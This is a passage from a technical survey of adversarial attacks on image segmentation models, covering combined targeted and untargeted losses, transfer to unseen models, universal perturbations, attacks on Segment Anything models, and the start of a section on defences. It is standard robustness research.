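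Any benefit of a fixed target must therefore come from a better search. One plausible explanation is that a shared target pushes neighbouring pixels of the same object towards the same class. Without it, these pixels can have different highest-scoring wrong classes, which can also change from step to step, so their gradients may partly cancel.

In a targeted attack, maximizing $z_t - z_y$ can leave a third class with the highest logit. Suppose a pixel's true class is road, with a logit of 4, the target is car, with a logit of 1, and pavement has a logit of 3.5. If the logits could move freely along the combined gradient, road would fall below pavement once the road and car logits had each changed by 0.5, but car would not overtake pavement until they had each changed by 2.5. Between those points, the model would label the pixel "pavement". A targeted margin loss, $z_t - \max_{k \neq t} z_k$,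 avoids this by always comparing the target with the highest-scoring other class.

### Dense Adversary Generation

The original combined attack on segmentation is Dense Adversary Generation. Xie and colleagues wrote down the logit difference directly, without starting from cross-entropy. With $\pi$ as the random permutation of classes that sets their targets, they lower

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(z_{y_i,i} - z_{\pi(y_i),i}\big).$$

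At each step $m$, only the active pixels $A_m$, those that still have their true label, contribute to the gradient:

$$r^{(m)} = \sum_{i \in A_m}\big(\nabla_x z_{\pi(y_i),i} - \nabla_x z_{y_i,i}\big), \qquad x^{(m+1)} = x^{(m)} + \frac{0.5}{\|r^{(m)}\|_\infty}\, r^{(m)}.$$

Xie and colleagues recommend the active set because it reduces computation. A more important reason is that the gradient is constant, so without the set a pixel would keep contributing at full strength after it had flipped.

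The scaling limits the largest change in one step to half a colour level, and the other values change in proportion, whereas PGD moves nearly every value by the full step. Xie and colleagues' attack runs for at most 200 steps on segmentation models, with no limit on the total change. The steps could add up to 100 levels, but every change in their printed example stays below 10.

The attack was tested on four FCNs with 736 Pascal VOC images. It reduced mIoU from 65.49% to 4.09% on the FCN built from the VGG image classifier, and the other three ended between 3.98% and 4.18%. Adding the same perturbations with their values randomly rearranged left the VGG-based network at 65.47%, so the damage came from the perturbations' pattern, not their size.

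These results show that a masked combined objective can ruin the output of an ordinary FCN. They do not show how much each objective contributes, because Xie and colleagues report no scores for either objective alone. The mIoU against the true labels also does not measure how many pixels reached the class that the permutation assigned.

The later results of Rony and colleagues for Dense Adversary Generation can't fill this gap, because their version uses a different loss. Its untargeted form lowers $z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k$, and its targeted form lowers $\max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t$. Both clip the loss at zero, so pixels that already meet the attack's goal stop contributing. Both are margin losses in which the competing class can change during the attack, and neither uses the permuted labels of the original. Their version also never tries to shrink a successful perturbation, so its perturbation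 sizes partly reflect how it searches.

### Comparisons on segmentation models

No published experiment appears to have tested the untargeted objective alone, the targeted objective alone and both together on one segmentation model with the same target map, number of steps and perturbation budget. Some comparisons come close, but each also changes something else.

For margin losses, the closest evidence comes from Rony and colleagues' two PGD attacks. The DLR, a rescaled margin, mostly beat cross-entropy in untargeted attacks and always lost to it in targeted ones. Adding a moving pull to the untargeted push therefore seems to help, while adding a push to the targeted pull does not. Both results fit the gradient lengths above. The untargeted margin reduces the share of finished pixels in the gradient, while the targeted margin increases it. However, the DLR also divides by a gap between logits,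 which changes each pixel's influence in a way that a plain sum of the two objectives would not.

*Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) also tested the untargeted aim, using aerial and satellite images. It compared several attacks with the same step size and five steps each. One used cross-entropy on the true labels. Another, called C&W after Carlini and Wagner, is described as raising a wrong class above all the others. That description fits a margin loss, but the printed formula contains only a generic training loss. The table gives each attack's success rate, in per cent, on the network whose gradients it used, first for the Vaihingen images and then for Zurich Summer.

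| Network | Cross-entropy | C&W | Mixup-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s | 36.65 / 25.10 | 64.28 / 60.56 | 65.97 / 46.55 |
| U-Net | 41.82 / 25.69 | 62.85 / 44.91 | 58.78 / 52.41 |
| PSPNet | 32.14 / 26.81 | 42.83 / 38.14 | 53.41 / 39.13 |
| LinkNet | 38.23 / 30.64 | 55.37 / 48.94 | 55.71 / 40.61 |

C&W did better than cross-entropy in all eight cases, by 11 to 35 percentage points. If its loss is the usual margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, this is fairly direct evidence that an untargeted attack on segmentation gets stronger when it also pushes pixels toward that wrong class, at least over a short run. It doesn't show that a fixed target would help.

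The pull alone again seems to be enough for the targeted aim. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran PGD and Dense Adversary Generation on the same ADE20K models with the same target maps. The attacker could change only a 150-by-150-pixel square in a corner of the image. The "Permute" map replaces every class in the image with one absent from it, and the "Strip" map consists of stripes of such absent classes. The scores are mIoU with the target map, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

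| Model | PGD, Permute / Strip | Dense Adversary Generation | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 54.73 / 47.80 | 49.32 / 40.01 | 58.43 / 52.69 |
| UPerNet with DeiT | 81.64 / 88.26 | 79.16 / 85.11 | 84.48 / 91.31 |
| SeMask with Swin | 30.58 / 30.47 | 30.60 / 26.11 | 33.94 / 32.91 |

PGD reached a higher overlap in five of these six comparisons and was 0.02 points behind in the other. With a defence added to the models, it was ahead in all six. Targeted PGD normally uses only the pull, so the result counts against adding the push when the attacker wants a particular map. It is weak evidence about the loss, though, because the two attacks also take their steps differently. The original Dense Adversary Generation also stops working on a pixel as soon as it has any wrong label, which would lower its overlap with the target under any loss.

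### Adding a loss on internal features

Some attacks combine a loss on the network's output with a loss on its internal features. The feature loss can also be targeted, but its target is a set of feature values rather than a class for each pixel.

The Mixup-Attack of Xu and Ghamisi is of this kind. It blends ten training images into one image $\tilde{x}$ and makes the early features of the attacked image resemble those of the blend. If $f_j$ are the features in the network's first pooling layer, the attack raises

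$$-\sum_j f_j(x)\log\frac{f_j(x)}{f_j(\tilde{x})} + \beta\,L(x,y).$$

The first term pulls toward the blend, and the second pushes away from the true labels. The weight $\beta$ is only 0.0005, but the push may still matter because the two terms have different scales.

Their ablation built perturbations with an FCN-8s and tested them on SegNet, whose gradients the attack did not use. Cross-entropy alone had a success rate of 24.57% on Vaihingen and 18.11% on Zurich Summer. Adding the feature pull raised these rates to 70.20% and 52.16%. Momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one, added less than two points. The target of the feature pull also matters. A variant that cuts the ten images into strips instead of blending them reached 40.92% and 44.68% without momentum, although it also used a larger $\beta$.

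On classifiers of whole aerial scenes, the same addition raised the success rate from 31.71% to 64.57% on one dataset and from 56.40% to 64.54% on another. None of these ablations tests the feature pull by itself, so the large gains could come from the pull alone, with cross-entropy contributing little. The gains also occurred on a hidden network. On the networks whose gradients the attacks used, the Mixup-Attack beat C&W in only five of the eight cases in the table above.

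Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, did test both parts separately. Their attack CIRA acts on the backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features before a final part assigns classes. It raises the cosine similarity between the backbone's output $b$ and a random vector $r$. CIRA+ adds cross-entropy on the true labels with equal weight:

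$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \tfrac12 L(x+\delta, y) + \tfrac12 \cos\big(b(x+\delta),\, r\big).$$

Cross-entropy alone, CIRA and CIRA+ each ran for 120 steps with the same optimiser and a budget of 0.03, or 7.65 levels. The table shows the mIoU of six PSPNet models on Cityscapes after each attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The last column uses the lowest score for each image across these three attacks and two PGD runs.

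| Training | Cross-entropy | CIRA | CIRA+ | Lowest per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DDC-AT, half of each batch attacked | 12.96 | 10.89 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| PGD, half of each batch attacked | 14.83 | 14.38 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PGD, whole batch attacked | 11.19 | 35.09 | 13.79 | 10.13 |
| CIRA+ with two steps, whole batch | 6.27 | 19.41 | 9.91 | 5.15 |
| CIRA+ with three steps, whole batch | 10.02 | 25.66 | 12.27 | 9.60 |

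Combining the losses made the attack much stronger on the two models trained with attacked images in only half of each batch. Neither loss alone brought their mIoU below 10%, but the two together brought it below 1%. On the three models trained only on attacked images, however, the combined loss, CIRA+, was between two and four points weaker than cross-entropy alone.

Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that training on half-attacked batches makes the output gradients misleading without making the model robust. If so, the feature term would help the attack get past those gradients. A better loss on the output can apparently do the same. Croce and colleagues reduced a DDC-AT model for Pascal VOC to zero accuracy at 8/255 using masked cross-entropy, without a feature loss. The datasets differ, but the comparison suggests CIRA+ gained so much partly because plain cross-entropy was a weak baseline.

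### Evidence from image classifiers

Research on classifiers offers cleaner tests of push and pull, although an attack there has only one label to change. The most relevant concern universal perturbations that move images of one class, the source, into another, the sink, while leaving other classes alone. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, lower the following loss on images of the source class $s$, with sink $t$:

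$$\max\Big(z_s - \max_{k \neq s} z_k,\; 0\Big) + \max\Big(\max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t,\; -D\Big).$$

The first term lowers the source class's logit until it is no longer the highest. The second raises the sink class's logit until it exceeds all the others by $D$. If the logits are 4 for the source, 1 for the sink and 2 for a third class, the first term is 2 and the second is 3. Reducing both terms together lowers the source logit twice as strongly as it raises either of the others. Another term, a cross-entropy loss, preserves the labels of images from other classes.

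Benz and colleagues report worse results when they drop either the push or the pull. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a perturbation made with only the pull and preserving terms moved 87.6% of source images into the sink class, along with 35.3% of images from the other classes. However, the pull term also lowers the score of whichever class currently leads, so the test compares one combined loss with another.

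It also measures selectivity more than strength. When Benz and colleagues kept both attack terms but removed the preserving term, the perturbation moved nearly all source images into the sink class, along with 98.7% of the other images. The attack evidently did not need more strength.

In another test, they replaced the two margins with cross-entropy terms for the source and the sink. On CIFAR-10, this moved 85.9% of source images and 49.3% of the others. They attribute this result to cross-entropy changing all the logits and having no limit at which it stops. The first cannot be the cause, because their two terms have equal weights and add up to $z_s - z_t$, so their effects on all other logits cancel. The missing limit is the likelier cause, because it lets images already in the sink continue to shape the perturbation. On ImageNet, the cross-entropy version did about as well as the second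 margin alone, so the drawback does not appear on every dataset.

In *GAP++*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) train a generator that produces a perturbation for any requested target class, and they want the same generator to handle untargeted attacks. They call the targeted and untargeted losses "incompatible" because the attacker minimises one and maximises the other. Changing the sign of one loss makes it possible to add them, but the untargeted loss has no upper limit, so it could come to dominate the training of a network that must serve both aims.

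Mao and colleagues replace the untargeted loss with one that pulls the prediction toward the least likely class. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, their joint generator reduced accuracy more than an earlier generator trained only for untargeted attacks in 17 of 24 settings. They report an average gain of two to three percentage points. Learning several attack tasks together may have helped, but both parts of the loss pull predictions toward a class, and they apply to separate requests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of pushing a prediction away from one class while pulling it toward another on the same image.

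More recent classifier results favour the combined objective. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared losses within APGD. What they call a targeted attack uses

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The numerator is the combined objective with a fixed target. The attack tries several targets, and any wrong label counts as a success. The table gives the accuracy left on three classifiers of the same design at 8/255.

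| Dataset | Cross-entropy, push only | DLR, moving target | Hybrid | Several fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

Adding a moving pull lowered accuracy by two to five points, and using several fixed targets lowered it by about one more. The fixed targets took 1,938 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 276 for the DLR loss. The hybrid got nearly the same result in 275 seconds by using its losses in sequence. It starts with cross-entropy, then moves away from an unlikely class for a few steps, and finishes with the DLR loss. Reversing the order left accuracy at 69.55% on CIFAR-10. Much of the gain from repeated fixed targets may thus have come from avoiding poor starting points, which would also explain how they can help when the moving margin already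 allows every wrong class.

### Keeping the worst result of several runs

Evaluators can also combine attacks without joining their losses. They run each attack separately and keep the most damaging result for each image. If $A_k(n)$ is the accuracy left on image $n$ by attack $k$, then over $M$ images

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\min_k A_k(n) \;\le\; \min_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} A_k(n).$$

Combining attacks by keeping the lowest score for each image is never weaker than using the best of those attacks alone. Joining their losses does not guarantee this. For CIRA+ on the PSPNet trained with PGD on whole batches, joining the losses left an mIoU of 13.79%, while keeping the lowest score for each image left 10.13%.

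SEA, the ensemble of Croce and colleagues, applies this method to the two masked cross-entropy losses and the Jensen–Shannon loss. On their robust Pascal VOC model at 12/255, accuracy was 31.5% after the best single run and 28.1% after SEA. The mIoU was 6.7% after the best single run and 5.5% after SEA. The ensemble takes three runs of 300 steps, but a longer single run might not have matched it, since extending the runs from 300 to 500 steps lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points. Matyasko and colleagues take the best of several fixed values of $q$, which is a similar ensemble built from one family of losses.

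Yuan and colleagues' patch experiments included AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that Croce and Hein designed for classifiers. It produced the highest overlap with the target on every model and both maps, and it beat PGD by about two to five points on the undefended models.

Keeping the worst result for each image means choosing one whole perturbation, so an ensemble of segmentation attacks cannot combine the pixels that different runs have flipped. If one run makes the left half of an image wrong and another makes the right half wrong, accuracy under the ensemble is still 50%. Optimizing a combined loss might produce a perturbation that makes both halves wrong, or it might fail on both because the gradients conflict.

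All three runs in SEA are untargeted, whereas AutoAttack for classifiers also includes runs with fixed targets. Adding a targeted run could improve SEA, since Maag and Fischer's attack targeting the least likely class caused the model to misclassify more pixels than plain untargeted cross-entropy did. The gain over SEA's stronger losses may be smaller. One more run of 300 steps would increase the ensemble's computation by a third, but trying many targets, as attacks on classifiers do, would require far more computation on large images.

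## Attacks on models, images and prompts the attacker has not seen

Most of the attacks described so far use the gradients of the model they attack. An attacker without those gradients needs a perturbation that transfers from a surrogate model to the victim model. Even with full access to a model, an attacker may not know which image the perturbation will be added to. If the model segments whatever a user points at, the attacker also may not know where the user will point.

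### Why perturbations transfer poorly, and targets worst

Let $g_s$ and $g_v$ be the gradients of the surrogate's loss and the victim's loss at the same image. One signed step on the surrogate changes the victim's loss by roughly

$$\varepsilon \sum_j g_{v,j}\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{s,j}).$$

If the signs of the two gradients agree no more often than chance, the terms mostly cancel, and the step affects the victim little more than random noise would. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied five ImageNet classifiers and found that the gradients of different models are orthogonal. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size below 2 colour levels fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. At about 23 levels, untargeted perturbations reduced the other classifiers' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. Targeted perturbations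 made on a single model almost never produced the target label on another.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* says that gradient methods rarely find targeted perturbations that transfer because the models' gradients are orthogonal. That can't be the whole reason, because orthogonal gradients hinder untargeted attacks too. Liu and colleagues also found that the decision boundaries of different models align well, which explains the difference better. A large enough change can therefore take an image out of its true class in both models, but the models may disagree about which class lies beyond the boundary. For example, the surrogate might relabel a road pixel as "wall" and the victim might relabel it as "pavement". An untargeted attack would then succeed on both models, but an attack with the target "wall" would succeed only on the surrogate.

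*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) later compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and also found that untargeted attacks transferred significantly better than targeted ones, even though a targeted attack counted as successful if the target was among the attacked model's five most likely classes. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that targeted attacks rarely transferred even between digit classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights.

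Segmentation adds its own difficulties. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *SegTrans* that a victim model can use context to recover the correct label, since a visible rider, for example, supports the label "motorcycle". They also made heat maps of the regions that most influenced each model's output, and these differed between models for the same image. A perturbation fitted to the surrogate's regions can therefore miss the victim's.

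Doing more damage to the surrogate does not make an attack transfer better. *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) attacked a surrogate PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone on Pascal VOC, then tested the perturbations on a victim PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone, whose clean mIoU was 78.4%. Plain PGD reduced mIoU to 7.7% on the surrogate and 54.7% on the victim. CosPGD and RP-PGD, which use refined losses, reduced the surrogate's mIoU further, to 1.8% and 0.4%, but left the victim's higher, at 56.6% and 63.8%.

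### An ensemble attack with both aims

A perturbation that fools several surrogates at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Liu and colleagues used this idea to make a large share of targeted perturbations transfer between classifiers. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, brought it to segmentation and tested both aims on the same victims. For a targeted attack with $N$ surrogates, they lower

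$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n L_n(x+\delta,\,t),$$

where $L_n$ is the loss of surrogate $n$ and $\alpha_n$ its weight. The starting weights are inversely proportional to the losses, so that no surrogate dominates. This matters for object detectors, whose losses can differ by a factor of nearly 60, but much less for segmentation models, which all use cross-entropy.

The attack can then query the victim by changing one weight slightly, rebuilding the perturbation and submitting the image. It keeps the weight that gives the lowest loss on the victim. Its twenty queries are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that conventional query attacks need. But computing the loss requires the victim's class scores, which an attacker may not see. The attack in *SegPAR* needs only labels, and it organises its search by class to save queries.

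The experiments used Cityscapes images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. All the surrogates had ResNet-50 backbones. The targeted attack aimed to relabel the whole region of the class covering the largest area, often road or building, as one of the classes to which the model gave the lowest probabilities there. Its success rate counts only the pixels in that region, so the attack did not have to preserve the predictions elsewhere. Both rates in the table are percentages.

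| Attack | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU without attack | 77.92 | 78.28 | 79.12 | 77.12 |
| Untargeted mIoU, 4 surrogates, no queries | 4.33 | 6.26 | 4.32 | 6.33 |
| Untargeted mIoU, 4 surrogates, 20 queries | 0.79 | 2.04 | 0.73 | 1.80 |
| Targeted success, 1 surrogate | 39.15 | 10.21 | 35.02 | 7.58 |
| Targeted success, 4 surrogates, no queries | 51.44 | 26.13 | 49.14 | 17.42 |
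| Targeted success, 4 surrogates, 20 queries | 91.51 | 64.28 | 87.19 | 63.88 |

Queries helped the targeted attack most on the ResNet-101 models, raising its success from between 17% and 26% to about 64%. Without queries, the targeted attack depended heavily on how closely the victim resembled the surrogates. Moving from a ResNet-50 victim to a ResNet-101 one cut its success by half or more, while the untargeted attack still brought mIoU down to about 6%. Success rate and mIoU measure different things, but this pattern would be expected if models agree on where a class's decision boundary lies but differ on which class is on the other side.

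Adding more surrogate models did not consistently improve the targeted attack. On the ResNet-50 PSPNet, its success rate without queries was 52% with two surrogates, 43% with three and 51% with four.

An ensemble can also make a perturbation work across tasks. Perturbations made on object detectors had almost no effect on a segmentation model, and vice versa. When Cai and colleagues combined two detectors and two segmentation models in one ensemble, a single targeted perturbation with a budget of 10/255 reached success rates of 60% to 70% on an unseen detector and an unseen PSPNet.

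These results are now mainly of historical interest because every victim model was a convolutional network with a ResNet backbone. Newer transfer attacks achieve more with a single surrogate, but the two main ones from 2025 are only untargeted.

### Attacking features and fragments

The FSPGD attack uses features from a middle layer of the surrogate model instead of the model's output. Park and colleagues, who designed it, noticed that a segmentation network gives separate objects of the same class, such as two cars, very similar features. A perturbation then repeats much the same pattern on every car, which they think makes it less likely to work on another model.

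Let $f_x(i)$ and $f_a(i)$ be the features of the clean and the attacked image at position $i$, let $\cos$ be their cosine similarity, and let $Q$ be the set of pairs of positions whose clean features have a similarity above 0.5. Up to constant factors, the attack raises

$$-\frac{t}{T}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\cos\big(f_x(i), f_a(i)\big)\;-\;\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\operatorname*{mean}_{(p,q)\in Q}\cos\big(f_a(p), f_a(q)\big)$$

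at step $t$ of $T$. Early steps make the cars unlike one another, and later steps make everything unlike the clean image. The later part works fairly well alone and the early part hardly at all. Adding them with fixed equal weights was no better than the later part alone, so the gain comes from the schedule.

The table gives the mIoU of four Cityscapes victim models on images with perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 PSPNet, using 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. NI-FGSM is a momentum-based attack from image classification. Mask2Former and SegFormer are transformer models.

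| Attack | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.65 | 67.16 | 60.58 | 68.24 |
| PGD | 18.80 | 19.35 | 48.92 | 59.66 |
| CosPGD | 24.90 | 26.65 | 50.31 | 60.53 |
| Dense Adversary Generation | 36.76 | 33.47 | 50.24 | 60.64 |
| NI-FGSM | 15.07 | 17.07 | 44.43 | 50.09 |
| FSPGD | 5.12 | 3.29 | 41.30 | 47.30 |

FSPGD did the most damage in every case, but both transformers kept more than two thirds of their clean mIoU. In the other direction, from transformer to CNN, perturbations built on SegFormer reduced the ResNet-50 PSPNet to 10.1%. Dense Adversary Generation, which combines an untargeted and a targeted aim, transferred worse than plain PGD here. However, it also damaged the surrogate less, and neither method transferred consistently better when SegFormer was the surrogate, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect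 of combining the two aims.

Neither part of FSPGD's loss uses true labels or labels chosen by the attacker. Park and colleagues do not test a targeted version, which would need target features to move the image's features toward.

SegTrans keeps the ordinary cross-entropy and changes the image instead. It divides the image into a grid of 16 cells, keeps one random rectangle in each cell and blacks out the rest. With $m_j$ as the mask for one such copy and $\odot$ for multiplication value by value, each step raises the loss over five copies:

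$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} L\big((x+\delta)\odot m_j,\; y\big).$$

The surrogate receives only fragments, so the perturbation cannot depend on one particular arrangement of context. Song and colleagues report an "attack success rate" that is the number of mIoU points lost. The next table uses it to calculate the mIoU remaining on a DeepLabV3+ model with a ResNet-101 backbone, whose clean mIoU on Pascal VOC is 75.6%. The surrogate is an FCN and the perturbation budget is 8/255. The last column gives the root-mean-square change to a colour value, calculated from the paper's image-quality scores.

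| Attack | mIoU left | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.7% | 3.3 levels |
| Ensemble attack of Cai and colleagues | 25.7% | 3.3 levels |
| MI-FGSM (PGD with momentum) | 24.5% | 6.3 levels |
| SegTrans | 13.0% | 7.5 levels |

All four attacks have the same limit of 8 levels, but SegTrans changes nearly every pixel value by almost that much, while PGD uses less than half of the limit. This probably explains some of SegTrans's lead. Perturbation size doesn't explain every difference between the attacks, since the ensemble attack does far more damage than PGD with changes of the same size. SegTrans is also about twice as fast as the ensemble attack.

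The surrogate's backbone affected the results much more than its architecture, although the paper concludes that the choice of surrogate matters little. Four architectures with ResNet-50 backbones left the same victim between 13.0% and 17.5%, while FCN surrogates built on MobileNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 left it at 40.6%, 13.0% and 2.1%. This is consistent with the backbone gap in the ensemble experiments. SegTrans, too, has only untargeted tests, although it would be easy to put a target map into its loss and minimize that loss.

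### One perturbation for unseen images

Metzen and colleagues built their universal perturbations by averaging gradients over training images. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, instead trained a generator that turns a fixed random pattern into the perturbation. A variant takes each image as input and produces a new perturbation for it.

With $H$ as the cross-entropy between the prediction and a label map, training lowers

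$$-\log H(\text{prediction},\, y) \quad \text{(untargeted)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \log H(\text{prediction},\, t) \quad \text{(targeted)}.$$

The logarithm divides the gradient by $H$, so if it applies to each image separately, images with a large $H$ count for less. In an untargeted attack, these are the images that the perturbation already fools, so training concentrates on the others. In a targeted attack, however, they are the images still far from the target, so training concentrates on those already close to it.

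Untargeted and targeted attacks were both tested against the same FCN-8s model on half-size Cityscapes images. The target was the fixed street scene that Metzen and colleagues had used, and the results for universal perturbations are close to theirs.

| Budget (levels) | Targeted success, universal | Targeted success, per image | Untargeted mIoU, universal | Untargeted mIoU, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
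| 5 | 79.5% | 87.0% | 12.8% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 96.3% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

The 92.1% and 4.0% figures cannot show which aim is easier, because the first is a share of pixels and the second is an average over classes. For example, if road covers 38% of the pixels and the model labels everything "road", the mIoU is only 2%, even though 38% of the pixels are labelled correctly.

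Requiring one pattern for all images weakens both the targeted and the untargeted attack. At 10 levels, it roughly doubles the share of pixels that miss the target, from 3.7% to 7.9%, and the untargeted mIoU, from 2.1% to 4.0%.

More recent universal attacks on semantic segmentation have been untargeted. *PB-UAP* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) pushes the model's output away from both the true labels and its output on the clean image, and pushes the image's coarse, low-frequency content away from the original. On Pascal VOC, a universal perturbation of 10 levels reduced the mIoU of PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone to 16.5%, compared with 44.9% for a universal version of SegPGD. The printed loss gives misclassified pixels a weight of 0.7 and correct ones 0.3, the reverse of what SegPGD does. The higher weight may help keep pixels misclassified, because tuning a universal perturbation on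 the next batch of images can undo earlier successes, but that is a guess.

### When the output is a mask without a class

Promptable models take a prompt along with the image. Given a point or a box, Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) returns a mask, a yes or no for every pixel, of the object there. As *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) points out, these masks have no semantic labels, so there is no wrong class to choose. With $M(x,p)$ as the mask for image $x$ and prompt $p$, and $c$ as some low threshold, the two aims become

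$$\text{IoU}\big(M(x+\delta,p),\,M(x,p)\big) \le c \qquad \text{and} \qquad M(x+\delta,p) = T,$$

where $T$ is a mask that the attacker has chosen. The obvious choice is the empty mask, which makes the object vanish. An empty mask has an IoU of zero with any other mask, so hitting this one target also gives the best possible untargeted score. Much of the difference between the aims disappears, and it returns only when the attacker wants a particular false shape.

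The unknown prompt is a new difficulty. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, found that a perturbation made for one prompt overfits to it. They therefore attack the image encoder, which processes the image without the prompt. With $f$ as the encoder's features and $d$ as a distance between them, an attack can move the features away from the original or toward those of some other image $\hat{x}$:

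$$\max_\delta\; d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\delta\; d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(\hat{x})\big).$$

They argue that pushing the surrogate's features away from their original values gives the attack no particular direction. The features may end up matching no natural image, and the change may be only noise to another model and have no effect on it. The features of a real image are meaningful to every model, so moving toward them should transfer. On 100 images, moving toward a real image's features changed the features of the surrogate and of an unseen model by similar amounts, while pushing away hardly changed those of the unseen model.

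They then compared existing attacks of both kinds with their own, which first warps the image until its structure differs strongly from the original while its features stay within an attacker's reach, and then pulls the original image's features toward those of the warped copy. The table gives the mIoU after applying perturbations built on SAM-B, the smallest SAM model, with a budget of 8/255 and nearly 99,000 masks.

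| Attack | SAM-B (surrogate) | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the original (TAP) | 63.5 | 75.1 | 77.4 | 37.7 |
| Toward another image (AA) | 61.1 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 32.6 |
| Toward a deformed copy | 51.5 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 28.8 |

AA beats TAP by 2.4 points on the surrogate and by 4.4 to 5.0 points on the unseen models, which supports the argument about transfer. However, the two attacks differ in more than direction, and even the best perturbation left SAM-H at 69%. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) also cautions that attacks which maximise feature distance are not guaranteed to transfer to models built on top of SAM.

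This is compatible with the finding that targeted attacks transfer worse, because here the target only guides the search and any damaged mask counts as a success. Lu and colleagues also expect the effect to be specific to models without classes. They argue that in a semantic segmentation model, moving away from the original features in any direction tends to bring in features of some other class. The good transfer of FSPGD, which only pushes features away from the original, fits this view, although the Mixup-Attack also made large gains on such models while pulling features toward a target.

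Their paper comes close to testing both directions together. Its formula for the final perturbation combines the pull with a push away from the original, supposedly to speed up the attack. But the printed algorithm contains only the pull, so the results can't show whether the push helps.

Attackers have more to overcome in SAM2, SAM's successor, because it segments video and keeps the user's prompt and a memory of earlier frames. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested DarkSAM, a universal attack designed for SAM, on two video datasets at 10/255. DarkSAM cut SAM's performance by 98% but SAM2's by only 22%. The paper's own attack turns the object into background, moves the features away from those of the clean frame and makes consecutive frames unlike each other, so that the memory causes errors.

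SAM3 also accepts a noun phrase and segments everything that matches it. A detector first scores whether the object is present at all, and Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, attack that score. With $r^{t}$, $r^{p}$ and $r^{b}$ as the presence logits for a text, a point and a box prompt, one part of their loss is the average over frames of

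$$(r^{t}-\tau)^2 + (r^{p}-\tau)^2 + (r^{b}-\tau)^2, \qquad \tau = \log\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -4.6.$$

This term pulls the presence probability toward a fixed target of 1%. Its gradient shrinks as a logit nears $\tau$, from 15.2 at a logit of 3 to 1.2 at a logit of −4, so prompts that the perturbation already defeats stop dominating the optimization. A second term does the same for the detector's local scores, with five times the weight on boxes, and a third keeps the local probabilities similar across prompt types. The last term pushes the changes in the model's memory away from those in the clean video. At every stage, the attack trains on the prompts hardest to defeat.

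One universal perturbation of 10 levels, trained on images from the SA-CO dataset, reduced SAM3's mIoU on that dataset's videos from 68.5% to zero with text prompts. On three other video datasets, it reduced mIoU to between 6% and 8% with point prompts, but only to between 25% and 41% with box prompts. A box gives the model more information than a point, which may be why it is harder to defeat. The text result is harder to compare with these, because the tests used text prompts only on SA-CO.

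In the ablation on SA-CO, the full attack left a lower mIoU for all three prompt types than any version missing one of the four loss terms or the search for hard prompts. Only the memory term pushes the model away from its clean behaviour, so adding a push to a pull helped in this case. But the push and the pull act on different parts of the model, and the ablation does not show what would happen if both acted on the same score. Zhou and colleagues warn that the attack may not carry over to SAM, SAM2 or ordinary segmentation models, because it is built around the presence score.

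## How defences and detectors fare against each kind of attack

The best-known defences for segmentation models were designed to stop untargeted attacks. Whether they also stop a targeted attack depends largely on how many labels the target map changes.

### What untargeted robustness guarantees

Let $A$ be the share of scored pixels that keep their true label under the most damaging perturbation within the budget. If the target map is wrong at every scored pixel, each pixel that reaches its target is also misclassified, so

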